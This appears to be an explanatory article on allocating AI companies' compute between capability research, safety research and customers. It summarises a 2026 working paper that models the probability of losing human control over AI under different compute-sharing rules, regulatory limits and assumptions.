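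### Revenue that buys more chips

Moving compute to customers makes the plan cheaper for companies, because they can earn money from chips they would otherwise use for research. In the example, customer inference, including the part also used for training, rises from 21% to 52% of compute. If demand were high enough to keep prices steady, revenue would grow about 2.5 times. Anthropic had to limit its customers' use in early 2026, so there was clearly some unmet demand, but prices would probably fall if several companies expanded their services at once. Customers might also pay less for models that improved more slowly.

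The company could spend the extra revenue on more chips, and a percentage cap would then allow it more capabilities compute. If the revenue let it quadruple its fleet in a year instead of tripling it, the 15% cap would allow a third more capabilities compute at the end of that year. Regulators could prevent this by setting the cap in H100e-hours, but they would need a reliable way to convert between chips and would have to decide regularly how much the limit should grow.

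A larger fleet would also make a sudden end to the cap more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China deal that would slow software progress while both countries built huge amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, the new chips could make AI progress much faster than before.

The 15% cap has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A company that went from 15% back to 66% of its compute for capabilities would have 4.4 times as much for that work overnight. Regulators could make a sudden return harder by raising the cap in steps and requiring audits to continue after the cap ends.

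## Whether customers or capability research should supply extra safety compute

Dean and Larsen would take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. A company could instead take compute from its customers for safety and leave capability research alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare customers and capability research as sources of extra safety compute.

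Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, posted this working paper in October 2026 and revised it in November. It hasn't been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. He also repeated the calculations with independent numerical methods, which can catch mistakes in the code but can't show that the assumptions are right.

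Some earlier models did not include customers. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises one by Mckay Jensen, Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so safety can grow only by taking spending away from performance.

### The model and its two limits

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI reaches an "Automated Coder" milestone and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

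Let *x*, *s* and *i* be the shares for capability research, safety research and customers. *K* is total compute, *F* is the level of capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The main equations, with the baseline numbers filled in, are:

- *x* + *s* + *i* = 1
- Capability gained per month = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)
- Safety knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 0.05)]
- Hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × capability gained per month] × e^(−*S*)

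In the second equation, φ rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Research speed scales with the square root of research's share of compute, so halving that share slows research by only 29% and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

Half of the safety learning in the third equation needs no dedicated compute. For example, a company might learn some things by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

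The hazard is the monthly risk of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it (*h*) comes from each month spent at a given level of capability, and part (*k*) comes from each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. The hazard summed over the period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

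A regulator chooses the shares that make this probability as low as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. That value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so this limit lets the regulator take about 22% of their compute throughout the period. The regulator also can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the company. In the main results no delay exceeded 5.5 months, so only the limit on lost services restricted the regulator's choice.

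### The price of one more percentage point

Suppose customers have already given up as much as the 11.5% limit allows, at a steady rate. Capability research still has 50% of compute, safety has 14.8% and customers have 35.2%. The next percentage point for safety could come from either capability research or customers, and either way it would directly add the same amount to safety learning each month.

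Taking the extra percentage point of compute for safety from customers doesn't delay any new capability, while taking it from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. That delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each existing capability level for longer. In the baseline, the extra learning matters over five times as much as the extra exposure, so a point taken from research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

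Slowing research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research stops needing at the end of the period. How much this second delay matters depends on whether those chips can serve customers at all. In Gan's two extreme cases, customers' share of compute jumps to 95% when the period ends if all the chips can serve them, and stays at 45% if none can.

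| Source of the next point | Reduction in *H* | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Reduction in *H* per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Customers are the cheaper source in the first case and capability research in the second. The break-even point between them follows from the same numbers:

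- A point from research removes 1.25 times as much hazard, so research is cheaper if the point costs less than 1.25 × 1.26% ≈ 1.57% of services.
- The later arrival of better models costs 0.95%, leaving 0.62% for the wait for research's chips.
- If those chips would double the value of customers' services, the wait would cost 1.81%. The break-even increase in value is therefore 0.62 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 34%.
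- Because value follows the square root of compute, a 34% increase means a customer share of 35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%.

Taking extra safety compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of compute after the period, and more if they would end up with a larger share. In the model, the danger ends when the period does. If it continued afterwards, the threshold would rise to 66.2% at most.

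A looser limit on lost services favours taking compute from research, because each further percentage point taken from customers hurts them more when they have less left. Once the regulator can take more than 30.2% of the services, taking the next point from research does less harm, even if all the research chips could later serve customers.

### Giving safety its compute early

A steady safety share of 14.8%, paid for by customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Changing the share over time works better:

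| Rule, with services lost limited to 11.5% | Customers supply all the extra compute | Research may supply some, and its chips can later serve customers | Research may supply some, but its chips can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shares | 57.7% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| One change during the period | 52.1% | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Eleven changes | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |

The best customer-funded rule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and cuts that share to 5% by about month 15. The share starts high because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and because customers lose less at the start, when the company has less compute and its models are worse.

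Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the result by at most 0.9 percentage points, but the improvement is larger if customers can lose more compute. With a limit of 34.5% on customers' losses, the best rule that takes compute only from customers reaches 36.0%. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers this to 33.9% if the chips can later serve customers and 28.2% if they can't.

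Gan also tries a starting probability of catastrophe of 25% at full speed, which the best customer-funded rule cuts to 13.8%. The threshold stays at 63.5% because the change scales all the hazard equally. The model is therefore more useful for comparing customers and capability research as sources of safety compute than for predicting how safe the company would be.

### Assumptions that reverse the answer

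The 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month limit on delays come from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's August post. That example also put the probability at 40% under a stricter safety regime. Gan treated the 40% figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and used it to calculate how quickly safety research progresses. The large benefit of safety research in his results therefore partly reflects that judgement, and he calls the results conditional on it. He assumed the baseline compute shares, the tenfold speed-up and most of the other inputs himself.

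Several of these assumptions can reverse the choice of source:

| Assumption | Baseline | Research is cheaper even if its chips can later serve customers | Customers are cheaper even if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's initial share of compute | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Exponent on research compute (½ is a square root) | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent on customer services | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |
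| Safety learning that needs no compute | 50% | At 90% | No such case reported |
| Speed of safety learning, relative to baseline | 100% | No such case reported | Below 13.6% |

The length of the takeoff period, the growth of compute and the timing of the danger make little difference.

The limited real-world data on customer services favours taking compute from research. Gan cites estimates that when the price of using a language model falls by 1%, use rises by slightly more than 1%. This implies an exponent close to zero, far below the 0.25 at which research becomes the better source in every case. But these estimates cover short-run responses, and customers may respond more over a few years.

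The evidence on capability research's share is less clear. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research because this figure is above the 64% reversal point. But the 73% includes up to 7% for free users and about 4% for safety research. Subtracting these leaves about 62%, some of which was internal use unrelated to research. Capability research's share may therefore have been above or below 64%, and Gan accepts that a lower share is possible.

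He argues against taking more compute from Anthropic's customers, who are "already rationed". But if the share was below 64%, this shortage would favour taking it from them. In the model, unmet demand means that customers could use research's chips as soon as the period ended. This makes a delay more expensive and, with the other baseline assumptions, makes customers the cheaper source.

Safety work that also improves capabilities makes it harder to choose a rule in advance. Gan tested constant rules chosen before the regulator knew how safety research worked. Without such spillover, the chosen rule was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best rule for a regulator who knew. With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points under the 11.5% limit, because an informed regulator would have known that safety work was speeding up progress and could have required more of it.

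### Moving real machines

In the model, the company can change its compute shares instantly, and a chip is equally useful for safety research whether it came from inference or capability research. In practice, machines borrowed from inference mainly suit small jobs that can stop at short notice, while chips from capability research are more likely to be on a fast network and already have the right software and security controls.

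This difference could change the answer. If chips used for capability research can later serve customers, taking compute from customers removes about 35% more hazard for the same loss of services. That advantage disappears if a machine taken from customers supports less than about three quarters as much safety research as one taken from capability research.

Customers may lose less at first than the model predicts, because safety evaluations could run at night on inference machines that customers don't need until morning.

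Delays matter most when the rule puts safety first. Suppose safety stayed at 5% of compute for the first three months while engineers prepared the machines, and then followed the best customer-funded schedule. Gan's equations would then give a probability of catastrophe of about 58% instead of 51%, and the company would lose the whole benefit of acting early. A one-month delay would give about 53%. The company could recover some of that benefit if customers kept using the machines during the delay, because the regulator could then take more compute from customers later.

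Safety researchers would also need enough work for all these machines. On OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, the schedule would raise safety compute from 87,000 H100e to more than 580,000 on the first day. Because the model includes diminishing returns, this increase makes safety learning only about 1.8 times as fast. But the model doesn't account for a shortage of researchers or of experiments ready to run. If the safety teams could use only 10% of compute at first, learning would be about 1.2 times as fast, and the other machines taken from customers would go unused.

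Customers' share would fall from 45% to less than 17% on that first day, reducing the value of their services by about 39%. The 11.5% limit allows this because it applies to the whole period. At Anthropic, paying and free users together had about 34% of compute in early 2026, so moving the same 28 percentage points would leave them with about 6%. A company in that position would need a different schedule.

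The model also assumes that moving compute doesn't change how much the company has. This is reasonable in the short term, because a company like Anthropic has much of its capacity under long contracts. But the model contains no prices, so it leaves out lost revenue. Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion and the cost of serving paying customers at $2.4 billion, or nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar of that cost. Taking a dollar's worth of compute from customers could therefore lose the company several dollars of revenue straight away, while taking it from capability research would reduce revenue only later, when new AI models were delayed. Lost revenue would leave less money for chips, which would eventually slow capability research too.
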